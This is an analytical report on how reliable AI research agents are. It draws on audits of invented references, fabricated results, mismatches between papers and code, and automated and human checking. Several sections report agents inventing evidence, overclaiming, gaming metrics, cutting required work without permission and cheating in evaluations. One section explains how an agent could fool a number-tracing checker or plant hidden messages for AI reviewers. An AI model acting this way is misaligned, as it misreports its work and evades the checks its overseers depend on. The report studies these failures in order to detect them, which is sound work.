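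The two GPT-5 models also gave fewer references, about 3,300 and 3,600, while the other eight models gave between 5,400 and 9,100 from the same prompts. A model can lower its error rate by citing only papers it is likely to cite correctly. That is an improvement for anyone who has to check the references, but it doesn't mean the model can cite more papers correctly.

HALOGEN traces hallucinations to three causes. The model may misremember something in its training data, the data may have been wrong, or the data may have contained nothing relevant. A larger model should misremember less, but it still has to search for a paper that was missing from its training data.

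*GhostCite*, however, found that neither online search nor chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers, had a consistent effect across models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, by contrast, a model got many more entries fully right when it revised its draft against the official database record. Their procedure probably worked better because it gave the model the correct record, while ordinary search leaves the model to find the record and copy it.

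*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested several models by asking each for about 12,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. Author names were the least accurate field for every model. As models stop inventing whole works, wrong author lists may make up more of the errors that remain.

GPT-5 mini also allows a rough comparison with research agents. It had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models in *How LLMs Cite* but the highest rate of hallucinated evidence in Fei and colleagues' audit, at 61 of its 100 runs. The seven other models in the audit, all newer, ranged from 13 to 37. This only hints at progress since 2025, because the audit counts runs instead of references and GPT-5 mini was the only model to run in Codex.

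### Eight systems on the same tasks

Fei and colleagues' counts for each system on the same 100 tasks show which errors vary most. The table adds up their counts for related errors, and a total can exceed 100 because one run can contain several errors from the same group. The table leaves out a few patterns, mostly in how agents used the literature.

| Group of errors | Lowest total | Highest total | Ratio |
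|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources, methods and results | 34 (Opus 4.8) | 133 (GPT-5 mini) | 3.9 |
| Engineering faults | 65 (Opus 4.8) | 210 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 3.2 |
| Thin reasoning and ineffective self-review | 357 (GLM-5.2) | 529 (GPT-5 mini) | 1.5 |
| Claims the work does not support | 288 (Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2) | 350 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 1.2 |
| Shortcuts, gamed metrics and overclaiming | 494 (GPT-5 mini) | 582 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 1.2 |
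| All errors | 1,396 (Opus 4.8) | 1,818 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 1.3 |

Invented evidence and engineering faults make up only 13% of recorded errors but account for about half of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max. This fits the view that better models make fewer execution errors, as well as Fei and colleagues' claim that unsupported claims are about equally common everywhere.

Invented results and invented sources don't always occur together. Qwen3.7-Max invented results in 36 runs, while GPT-5 mini did so in only six, despite its record of inventing sources. Qwen3.7-Max also had the most execution faults, so it may have invented results when experiments failed. But GPT-5 mini had the second most execution faults, so these faults alone don't explain the difference.

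A stronger model can review its own work more thoroughly without producing a better paper. Opus 4.8's reviews were superficial in 18 runs, compared with 60 for GPT-5 mini. But in 84 runs Opus 4.8 found a serious flaw and kept its conclusion anyway, almost as many as GPT-5 mini's 87. Opus 4.8 also overclaimed or hid negative results in 86 runs, more than any system except Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it reasoned backward from its intended conclusion more often than any other system.

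The audit counts each pattern only once per run, so common errors look more stable than they are. Suppose unsupported claims occur at random and their average falls from four per paper to two. The share of papers with at least one would fall only from 98% to 86%. If a rare error fell from an average of 0.2 per paper to 0.1, the share would nearly halve, from 18% to 10%.

Much of the contrast remains after correcting for this effect under the same assumption. The average number of invented results per run would differ about 15-fold between the best and worst systems. The average number of conclusions that the method does not support, which appear in 72 to 81 runs per system, would differ only about 1.3-fold.

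Two kinds of unsupported claim vary between systems. Claims with no work behind them appeared in 46 of Claude Sonnet 5's runs and 77 of Qwen3.7-Max's. Code that differed from the described method appeared in 54 of GPT-5 mini's runs and 87 of Qwen3.7-Max's. These differences are too large to be chance, since a rate of about 60% in 100 runs has a standard error of only five points. The average number per run differed about 2.4-fold for the first kind and 2.6-fold for the second. Fei and colleagues consider both kinds more serious than an overstated result. The total for all five kinds of unsupported claim hides much of this variation because the other three kinds differ less, and because the system with the fewest errors of one of these two kinds did not have the fewest of the other.

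The judge's quota of issues could also have made systems look alike. To fill it, the judge may have looked harder for weak arguments in runs with few crashes or fabrications, which would raise the counts most for the stronger systems.

### Separating the model from the harness

Each model in Fei and colleagues' audit ran in only one harness, but six of the eight systems used Claude Code, so the harness alone can't explain the differences among those six. Depending on the model, invented results appeared in 3 to 36 runs and engineering faults in 65 to 210, the same ranges as for all eight systems. Some of this variation may reflect how well a model works with Claude Code, which Anthropic built and which may suit its own models best.

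The failures that all eight systems share are harder to attribute. They could come from the models, as Fei and colleagues believe, but every harness in the audit also accepted a paper without making the agent reconcile it with the run files. Because every harness lacked this step, the shared failures are not evidence that the models are at fault. Testing whether the harness matters would require adding the step while keeping the model the same.

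### What changed between releases

*Into the Unknown* gives the strongest evidence that newer models report their work more truthfully. It covers three releases of Claude Opus run in one harness and two GPT models run in another.

| Out of 15 papers per agent | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the integrity check | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Paper did not match the code | 15 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
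| Numbers contradicted the records | 12 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claimed work that was not done | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed the scientist's targets | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The other four agents (Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) passed the integrity check on no papers.

Progress was uneven. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of integrity criteria met fell from 65.3% to 59.5%, although the share of the scientists' own criteria met rose from 60.2% to 66.8%. Opus 5.5 improved on both, reaching 90.4% and 80.0%. With only 15 papers per agent, the initial drop in integrity could easily be chance. The later improvement is much harder to attribute to chance. Contradictory numbers appeared in 14 of Opus 5's papers and 5 of Opus 5.5's, and two equally truthful agents would differ by that much less than one time in 500.

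These results count against Fei and colleagues' prediction that unsupported claims are unlikely to disappear as models get stronger. The two audits may disagree partly because they tested different models. Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures in Fei and colleagues' audit, but it passed none of the integrity checks in *Into the Unknown*. Fei and colleagues' audit of eight models did not include the three that passed some of those checks. Unsupported claims may have been similarly common in those eight models and become less common in later ones.

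GPT-6 Astra's result should be read with more caution because Astra was also the judge. A model may miss the same errors when grading as it does when writing. Lee and colleagues checked the judge against the original authors' criticisms, but those were of papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check can't show whether Astra was lenient with its own work. The published breakdown of integrity failures also accounts for at most two of Astra's four failed papers, so the true figures may be slightly higher than the zeros in the table.

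The judge does not seem to have favoured OpenAI's models in general, since it passed Opus 5.5 on slightly more of the integrity criteria than GPT-5.6 Sol. Self-grading also can't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Astra's lead over Sol is less certain, because even without bias, two equally good agents would show a gap as large as 11 papers to 6 about one time in seven.

A model that writes more truthful papers can still game its scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the second-most integrity checks, but METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Reporting results truthfully and pursuing a score honestly may be separate behaviors, and a more capable model can also find more shortcuts. In *Into the Unknown*, each agent used held-out data during development in one to four of its papers, which is too few to show a trend.

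### More time on the same task

Lee and colleagues tested whether giving an agent more time could substitute for a better model by checking whether longer runs scored higher. They used Somers' D, which compares papers in pairs. It is the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

When different agents worked on the same problem, longer runs tended to have lower integrity scores (D = −0.31). Ignoring ties, the longer run scored lower in about two thirds of pairs. This mostly reflects differences between the agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run took 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's took 2.9, but Sol met far more of the criteria. Among papers by the same agent, D was close to zero (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18).

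Extra time may still help. The agents decided when to stop, and they may have worked longest on the problems they found hardest, which would hide a benefit. All nine also used their maximum reasoning effort, so the study didn't test what happens when a model reasons less.

Extra time may not help much, perhaps partly because the agent checks its work too leniently. Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs by hand and found this problem in 58 of them. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it did less than the task required without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

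An agent can check its work repeatedly and miss the same mistake each time, as Claude Fable 5 did on one problem. It planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing results and gave it the launch program's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this report in later reviews, so more reviews would not have helped unless it had gone back to the plan.

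### The cost of halving the error

Succi and colleagues base their argument on a pattern in the training of language models. As a model gets more training data, parameters or computation, its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the target, falls roughly as:

L(N) = A / N^α

Here N is the amount of the resource, A is a constant, and α measures how quickly the loss falls as N grows. To halve the loss, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). Succi and colleagues put α between 0.05 and 0.10 for language models. At 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, and at 0.05, about a million times. A Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over random samples, typically has an exponent of 0.5, so halving its error takes only four times as many samples. Numerical analysts already consider that slow.

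Coveney and Succi made this argument in an earlier paper, and critics replied that the exponent looks small partly because the loss has a floor above zero, since no model can predict every word of a text. If the floor is subtracted, the rest of the loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3, so halving it takes only eight times the resources.

Succi and colleagues answer that the floor, the part of the loss that no model could avoid, soon dominates. If the floor is 1% of the starting loss, then once N passes about a million, which is small for a language model, the floor is larger than the part that is still falling. Beyond that point, the total loss barely moves. This is correct, but it matters less than they suggest. If the total loss is 1.2 and the floor is 1.0, eight times the resources would lower the total to 1.1, a fall of only 8%, but would remove half of the avoidable loss. Someone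 hoping for a better model should care about the avoidable part, although halving it three times takes 512 times the resources.

They also explain why the exponent should be small, using a model by Sharma and Kaplan. Suppose it takes d independent quantities to describe the data. A learner divides this d-dimensional space into N cells and fits a linear function in each. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells and cuts the squared error by a factor of 16, or 2⁴. The error therefore falls as N^(−4/d), so α is about 4/d. Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. They expect a still smaller exponent for rough data, such as the velocities in a turbulent flow.

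The conclusion that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 doesn't follow, because 4/d is introduced as a lower bound and the exponent could be much larger. The conclusion holds only if 4/d is close to the true value.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody has shown that research agents' errors, such as invented references or mismatched code, fall in proportion to the loss. If they did, and the exponent were 0.1, Opus 5.5 would have needed more than a thousand times the training resources of Opus 5 to more than halve the number of papers with contradictory numbers. Such an increase is very unlikely between consecutive releases. Newer models also benefit from changes in training methods, which the formula leaves out.

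An agent can also write a program that solves the equations instead of predicting a scientific result itself. The accuracy then depends on the numerical method. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes only about 1.4 times the resources. The argument applies more directly when a model predicts the result without such a program. It may also apply to judgements the agent makes from memory, such as whether a result is physically plausible.

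### Better models or a required comparison

Fei and colleagues reason that agents already have the ability to catch unsupported claims. The agent wrote both the paper and the files that contradict it, so it could compare them if made to. If that is right, even a modest model should report its work accurately once someone requires the comparison.

*Into the Unknown* tests part of this prediction. The task description told every agent that the numbers in its paper had to trace to its logs, and the researchers relaunched agents to review their own workspaces. This was evidently not enough for most of the models, since six of the nine still had no truthful paper. Opus 4.8's papers differed from their code on all 15 problems, even though there was no time limit.

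The three successful models had the same instructions, so the difference must come from the models or the harnesses they ran in. The Opus releases shared a harness, so the newer model more likely explains the difference between them. It may have compared the paper with the files more carefully or made fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra and Opus 5.5 might also do worse if nobody asked for traceable numbers, but neither audit tested the same model with and without that requirement. Neither audit blocked a paper until its numbers matched the files.

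Coding errors have a similar limit. Engineering faults varied a lot among Fei and colleagues' systems, but circular validation, where the test relies on the conclusion it is meant to support, appeared in 64 to 74 of each system's runs. The code for such a test can run without errors and match its description, so comparing the paper with the files would not expose the problem either.

Astra improved on Opus 4.8 much more in honest reporting than in reaching the research goal. Each model missed at least one of the scientist's targets on nine of the 15 problems. But Astra met more of the scientists' criteria overall, 83.6% compared with 60.2%, so its research was probably better.

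## Automated checks on agents' work

None of the harnesses in the two large audits stopped an agent from submitting a paper that contradicted its own files. To block such papers, a developer needs a check that software can run on every paper, either a fixed program that compares the paper with the files or a judge model. Either can find only errors that are visible in the material it receives.

### What a checker can see

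A checker that has only the paper can test whether the text contradicts itself or gives impossible values. If 25 people each rate something in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention GRIM, a test that finds such averages. But most wrong numbers are possible values, and catching them requires access to more than the paper.

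| What the checker has | What it can find | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Contradictions, impossible values, weak research designs | A forecast error 1.41 times too large because of a wrong divisor |
| Logs and result files as well | Numbers from the wrong experiment, reruns the paper leaves out | Simulated values saved under the right name |
| Code as well | Simulated data, test data used in training, a method that differs from its description | A merge that silently drops students who missed the exam |
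| The ability to run the code | Missing rows, results that do not reproduce | An experiment that works but does not test the hypothesis |

*Survey of AI for Research v0*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes asking whether an agent claims more than its strongest check supports. By that standard, if someone has only traced the numbers in an agent's paper to its result files, the agent can claim that its code produced those numbers, but not that its method works.

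### Detection with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to a project's logs and code affects a judge model's ability to detect flaws. For each of the four flaws they had studied in AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, they assembled 200 projects by these systems, half of them with the flaw. They then asked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project had the flaw. They always gave it the task description and a set of detection rules, along with either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

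| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

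Given only the paper, the model was about as accurate as chance at detecting flaws. The logs and code helped with every flaw. For instance, a log of all the experiments shows which results the agent left out.

The size of the gain is less certain. The two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted these flaws by hand. To create a leak, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading them, and the 45.5% is only the result of guessing. The two planted flaws also had the largest gains, at 34.5 points for data leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse. The gains for the other two flaws, about 15 and 17 points, may be a better guide to flaws that agents produce themselves.

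Luo and colleagues supplied the logs and code together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also seem to have tested only reading the code, not running it.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this experiment, where half of the projects had the flaw. If only one project in ten had it, then out of 1,000 projects the model would catch 78 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. Such warnings are good enough for deciding which papers a person should read first, but not for rejecting any.

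### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a narrower program, which tests whether each number in a paper belongs to the result that its sentence describes. The program uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files, and anyone can see why it gave that answer.

The program starts with the paper's LaTeX source, the code that produces the typeset document. It extracts every number with at least two significant digits that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips plain whole numbers, most of which are counts or years. For each extracted number, it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

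The check then searches the result files and logs for entries that round to the number being checked, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. It ignores bulk data such as long arrays, as well as the agent's code and notes, because an agent repeating a number is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

Several entries may match, so the program compares words to find the right one. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path, the score is:

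score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The bars mean the number of words in a set. Suppose 12 words surround the number, the entry has six words, and three appear in both. That makes 15 different words, so the score is 3/√(15 × 12), or 0.22. An entry with a very long label scores lower because its extra words increase |C ∪ E|. The program takes the highest-scoring entry if its score is at least 0.12.

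A wrong number can match an entry with suitable words by chance. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the number in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy, and otherwise abstains.

In one paper, an agent wrote that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. The value 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in another agent's files, scored only 0.11, and the program abstained. Human annotators judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

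The researchers tested the program on the 211 results that annotators had traced by hand. It certified 85 of them, and the annotators had found 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 97%). On papers that the researchers had held back for a final test, the program certified about 23% of the numbers, after a correction for the sampling method. Of the numbers it did not certify, an estimated 57% were traceable.

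For a paper with 100 numbers, these rates work out roughly as follows.

| | Supported by the files | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Left for a person to check | 44 | 33 | 77 |

The program saves a person about a quarter of the work but lets through about two bad numbers. Treating the 77 numbers it does not certify as false would be a serious mistake, since that would reject 44 sound numbers to catch 33 bad ones. In the development sample, 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable, and at that rate 55 of the 77 would be sound.

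The program often abstains for mundane reasons. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that it had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and therefore many unrelated words. In six, the files held a dense grid of similar results, and a decoy matched a neighbouring result equally well. In the remaining 18, another entry, such as a line in a log, scored higher.

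The word score and the decoys guard against different errors. Requiring a minimum word score raised precision from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not raise it further. But when the researchers deliberately replaced numbers with wrong ones, the decoys cut the share of wrong numbers that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys would matter most with an agent that invents numbers.

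Matching words is still a crude way to identify a result. In the earlier example, an agent reported its best seed's error, 0.118, as an average over three seeds. The program would probably certify that number, because the entry for that seed is likely to share words such as "model", "test" and "error" with the sentence, and no decoy between 0.108 and 0.128 matches anything in the files.

### A language model with the same evidence

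A language model should be better than the program at telling an average from a single seed's result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passages and matching entries the annotators had seen, and compared it with the program on the 129 results they had not used to tune any method.

| | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were supported | Precision | Share of supported numbers found |
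|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Claude was as precise as the program and accepted far more of the supported numbers. Because it accepted so many more numbers, it also accepted more of the 53 unsupported ones in the full set of 211, 19 compared with the program's seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, the error the check was meant to catch.

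Subtracting the last row of the table from each of the other two suggests how the methods could work together. Claude accepted 50 numbers that the program had not certified, and 40 of them were supported. The program certified five that Claude rejected, and all five were unsupported. The researchers suggest letting the program certify what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review. Those five cases, though few, suggest that the model should also be able to reject numbers the program has certified.

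The researchers then ran the program on 99 papers from *Into the Unknown*. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the program found about half of the sound numbers in the hand-labelled sample both for Sol and for the other agents combined.

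That can't be the whole explanation. To certify 76% of Astra's numbers with a precision of about 92%, the program must have found at least 70% of the sound ones, compared with about a third across all agents. Astra's files must therefore also be easier for the program to match, perhaps because their labels are more descriptive. Astra's average also comes from only four papers.

The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. The judge checks only a few headline numbers per paper, so Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and the rest no better than weaker agents do. If so, its improvement over Opus 5 is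 smaller than the judge's verdicts suggest. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

### A second judge for the same papers

GPT-6 Astra, the judge in *Into the Unknown*, reached the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 124 of the 135 papers. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria.

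Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while Astra had passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, seven of which Claude passed. On individual integrity criteria, the two agreed 81.2% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.38. When either judge graded a paper more than once, it agreed with itself at least 93% of the time.

The share of criteria on which Claude failed papers was about five percentage points lower. This modest difference had a large effect on the pass rate because a paper must meet every criterion, and there are about 18 for integrity. If these were independent, raising the chance of passing each one from 94% to 97% would raise the chance of passing them all from 33% to 58%.

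Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Claude's failure rate was lower than Astra's by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 for the open-weight models and 2.2 for OpenAI's agents. The larger gap for Anthropic's agents may reflect favouritism, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The gap for OpenAI's agents also could not have been much larger, because Astra failed them on only 3.5% of the criteria.

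The judges ran in different harnesses and had different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason they disagreed. Nobody has checked which judge was right more often on the 438 disputed criteria. The finding that only 21 of 135 papers passed the integrity check therefore depends partly on the choice of judge. Doubling that number would be wrong, though, because the researchers chose their sample of 30 to include papers that had passed.

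### Agents that review each other

The largest trial of agents checking one another's work ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. Times Higher Education reports that 936 agents published 936 studies, mostly about AI itself, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. People at 35 laboratories chose the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses.

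The agents routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public. One posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" as soon as it found the mistake. In some groups, agents commonly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. In Fei and colleagues' audit, by contrast, agents usually noted a serious flaw and kept the conclusion. Having other agents as readers may have made a difference, but the laboratories also picked their own models, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

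In the study, two judge models also scored 202 of the agents' papers and a comparable set of human preprints without being told which were which, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
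| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Of the human papers, 89% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers, although the gap in novelty looks small here.

The scores for rigour are weak evidence that the agents' experiments were sounder. Times Higher Education quotes the study's description of its novelty and significance ratings as "text-based". If the judges also rated rigour from the text, they had the same kind of access as the model in Luo and colleagues' experiment, which was guessing. A paper that lists its seeds, controls and limitations looks rigorous even if its code is wrong. Hiding the author's identity also leaves the writing style visible, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing.

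The trial's other findings also give reason to doubt the scores. When evaluation relied on the text alone, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 9.32 for matching claims to evidence.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the submitted code on the original data and caught flaws that reviewers who read only the text had missed. According to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the trial, testing important review comments by running the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

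The report does not make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either way, only about half of the objections held up. Running the code would therefore help authors too, since it can show that an objection to a sound paper is mistaken. The 156 cases had all drawn important criticism, so they do not give an error rate for all 936 papers. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

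Reading a paper is more useful for judging its research design, which the text usually describes. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviews raised many of the objections that the experts made later, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But the reviews were too mild. R&D World reports that on one paper, the agent's own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

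### Shared blind spots and known checks

A judge may overlook an error because it would have made the same one. Three of Eulig's five agents, all running the same model, chose the same misleading measure of early light, and a judge running that model might well have accepted it. A 2026 study cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a reviewer running a different model from the agent can catch errors that a reviewer running the same model misses, though the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. Even two models from different developers may share a mistake if they learned it from similar data.

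An agent that knows how a check works can also tailor its work to pass. The tracing program would be easy to fool. If an agent saved a results file with values and label wording copied from its paper, most of the paper's numbers would probably pass.

An agent might end up getting unsupported numbers past an automated check without any plan to deceive. Suppose a harness rejected every paper until the checking program had certified all its numbers. Out of every 100 numbers, about 44 would be sound but uncertified, and the agent would have to reword sentences or rename entries to get them certified. It could then do the same for the 33 that are unsupported. Luo and colleagues mention a similar problem with judge models. Human researchers have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, often successfully, and an agent could do the same.

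Keeping the evidence where the agent can't change it would help, as it did when Atinafu and Cohen computed scores with a clean copy of the scoring code. The harness could record each result as the code produces it, then insert the numbers from that record into the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files instead of retyping them would prevent most of the misattribution they found. An agent could still insert the best seed's score into a sentence about the average, so someone would have to check the wording too.

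These checks would not have stopped the building-energy paper that Fei and colleagues audited, because anyone who reran its code would presumably get much the same advantage over the untrained baseline. A rule that rejects any baseline with a larger error than a naive forecast might have caught this case. But a developer has to think of each such rule in advance, and this one would not have caught the agent that tested its hypothesis about small firms on weights it had chosen itself.

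## Human verification in the research workflow

A person could have caught that last error before the agent ran any code, simply by asking where the weights came from.

### Where a person can check

People can check an agent's work at five points, and each exposes different errors.

| Stage | What the person does | Error this can catch | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Asks what result would prove the hypothesis wrong | A hypothesis that no result could refute | An experiment that doesn't test the hypothesis |
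| Analysis plan | Checks the data, baseline and main measure before the agent has results | Circular validation, a baseline nobody plans to tune | Code that departs from the plan |
| Code | Compares the script with the plan and counts rows | A merge that drops students, simulated data in place of real data | A correct result that the agent copies into the wrong sentence |
| Reported numbers | Traces each number to the experiment behind it | The best seed's score reported as an average | A wrong number that faulty code saved under the right name |
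| Final claims | Compares the abstract with the results and opens the cited works | Overclaiming, references that do not support the text | A plausible number from a silent error |

A person who reviews the plan can catch a bad design before the agent works on it for days. The reviewer can also withhold the test data until the agent has chosen its final method, so that the agent can't use test results to make that choice. Someone also has to compare the code with the approved plan, because agents don't always follow it. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent, for example, dropped the tree search that its project was about.

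Moderators and peer reviewers usually get involved only at the last stage, when they have little more than the paper to check. Neither of the two large audits of 2026 measured how many errors people catch at each stage, so the table lists what a careful person could find rather than what people usually find.

### What moderators and peer reviewers miss

False references are a good test of existing review because a reviewer can look them up without understanding the research. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. They estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still pass moderation.

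Moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so this figure doesn't mean that they checked the references and missed the false ones. They probably rejected many of the manuscripts for other faults, which also excluded the false references in them.

Journals have more opportunity to catch these errors. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The sample includes only preprints that journals eventually published, so it would miss any paper rejected because of its references. If this rate and the 78.8% rate for moderation applied to the same papers, about two thirds of false references (0.788 × 0.853) would get past both checks.

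A journal's prestige offers little protection against hallucinated references. The rate was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but in between it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Papers by larger teams had lower rates, perhaps because co-authors catch each other's mistakes or because large teams use language models less.

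Corrections after publication are rare. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study that found fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, including 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to set treatment guidelines. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers, none because of the false references.

### Errors in papers by people

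Human researchers also publish papers with mistakes that reviewers miss. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers published in a journal and at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicts a table. A second GPT-5 step removed false alarms.

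The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the earlier figure is the better estimate of how many mistakes people make without it. The rise could come from language models, more rushed writing or more complicated papers, and the study doesn't separate these causes. The count also rose within the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase.

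People reviewed 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in their own papers. If both rates held everywhere, the 3.8 flagged mistakes would correspond to about 5.3 real ones (3.8 × 0.832 / 0.60). This correction is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

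Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could affect the results or mislead a reader, in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers. Judging whether a mistake was substantive was harder than confirming it. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, human reviewers classified 86 as substantive and the checker classified 76, but both classified only 62 as substantive.

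We can't tell from these numbers whether agents are less reliable than people. The checker read only the paper, so it could find a wrong formula but not a mismatch between the paper and its code. Such mismatches were among the most common failures in *Into the Unknown*.

SAI Labs ran a test closer to that audit. Its agents tried to reproduce the claims of 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims, and the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of those 92. Some of the failures may be due to agent errors or missing data, so this is not an error rate for the papers. It does suggest that many human-written papers would not easily meet a rule that every number must trace to a file.

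### Agents write faster than people can review

The best evidence on review under pressure comes from software companies, where colleagues normally review each proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

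The table converts the company's review rates into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

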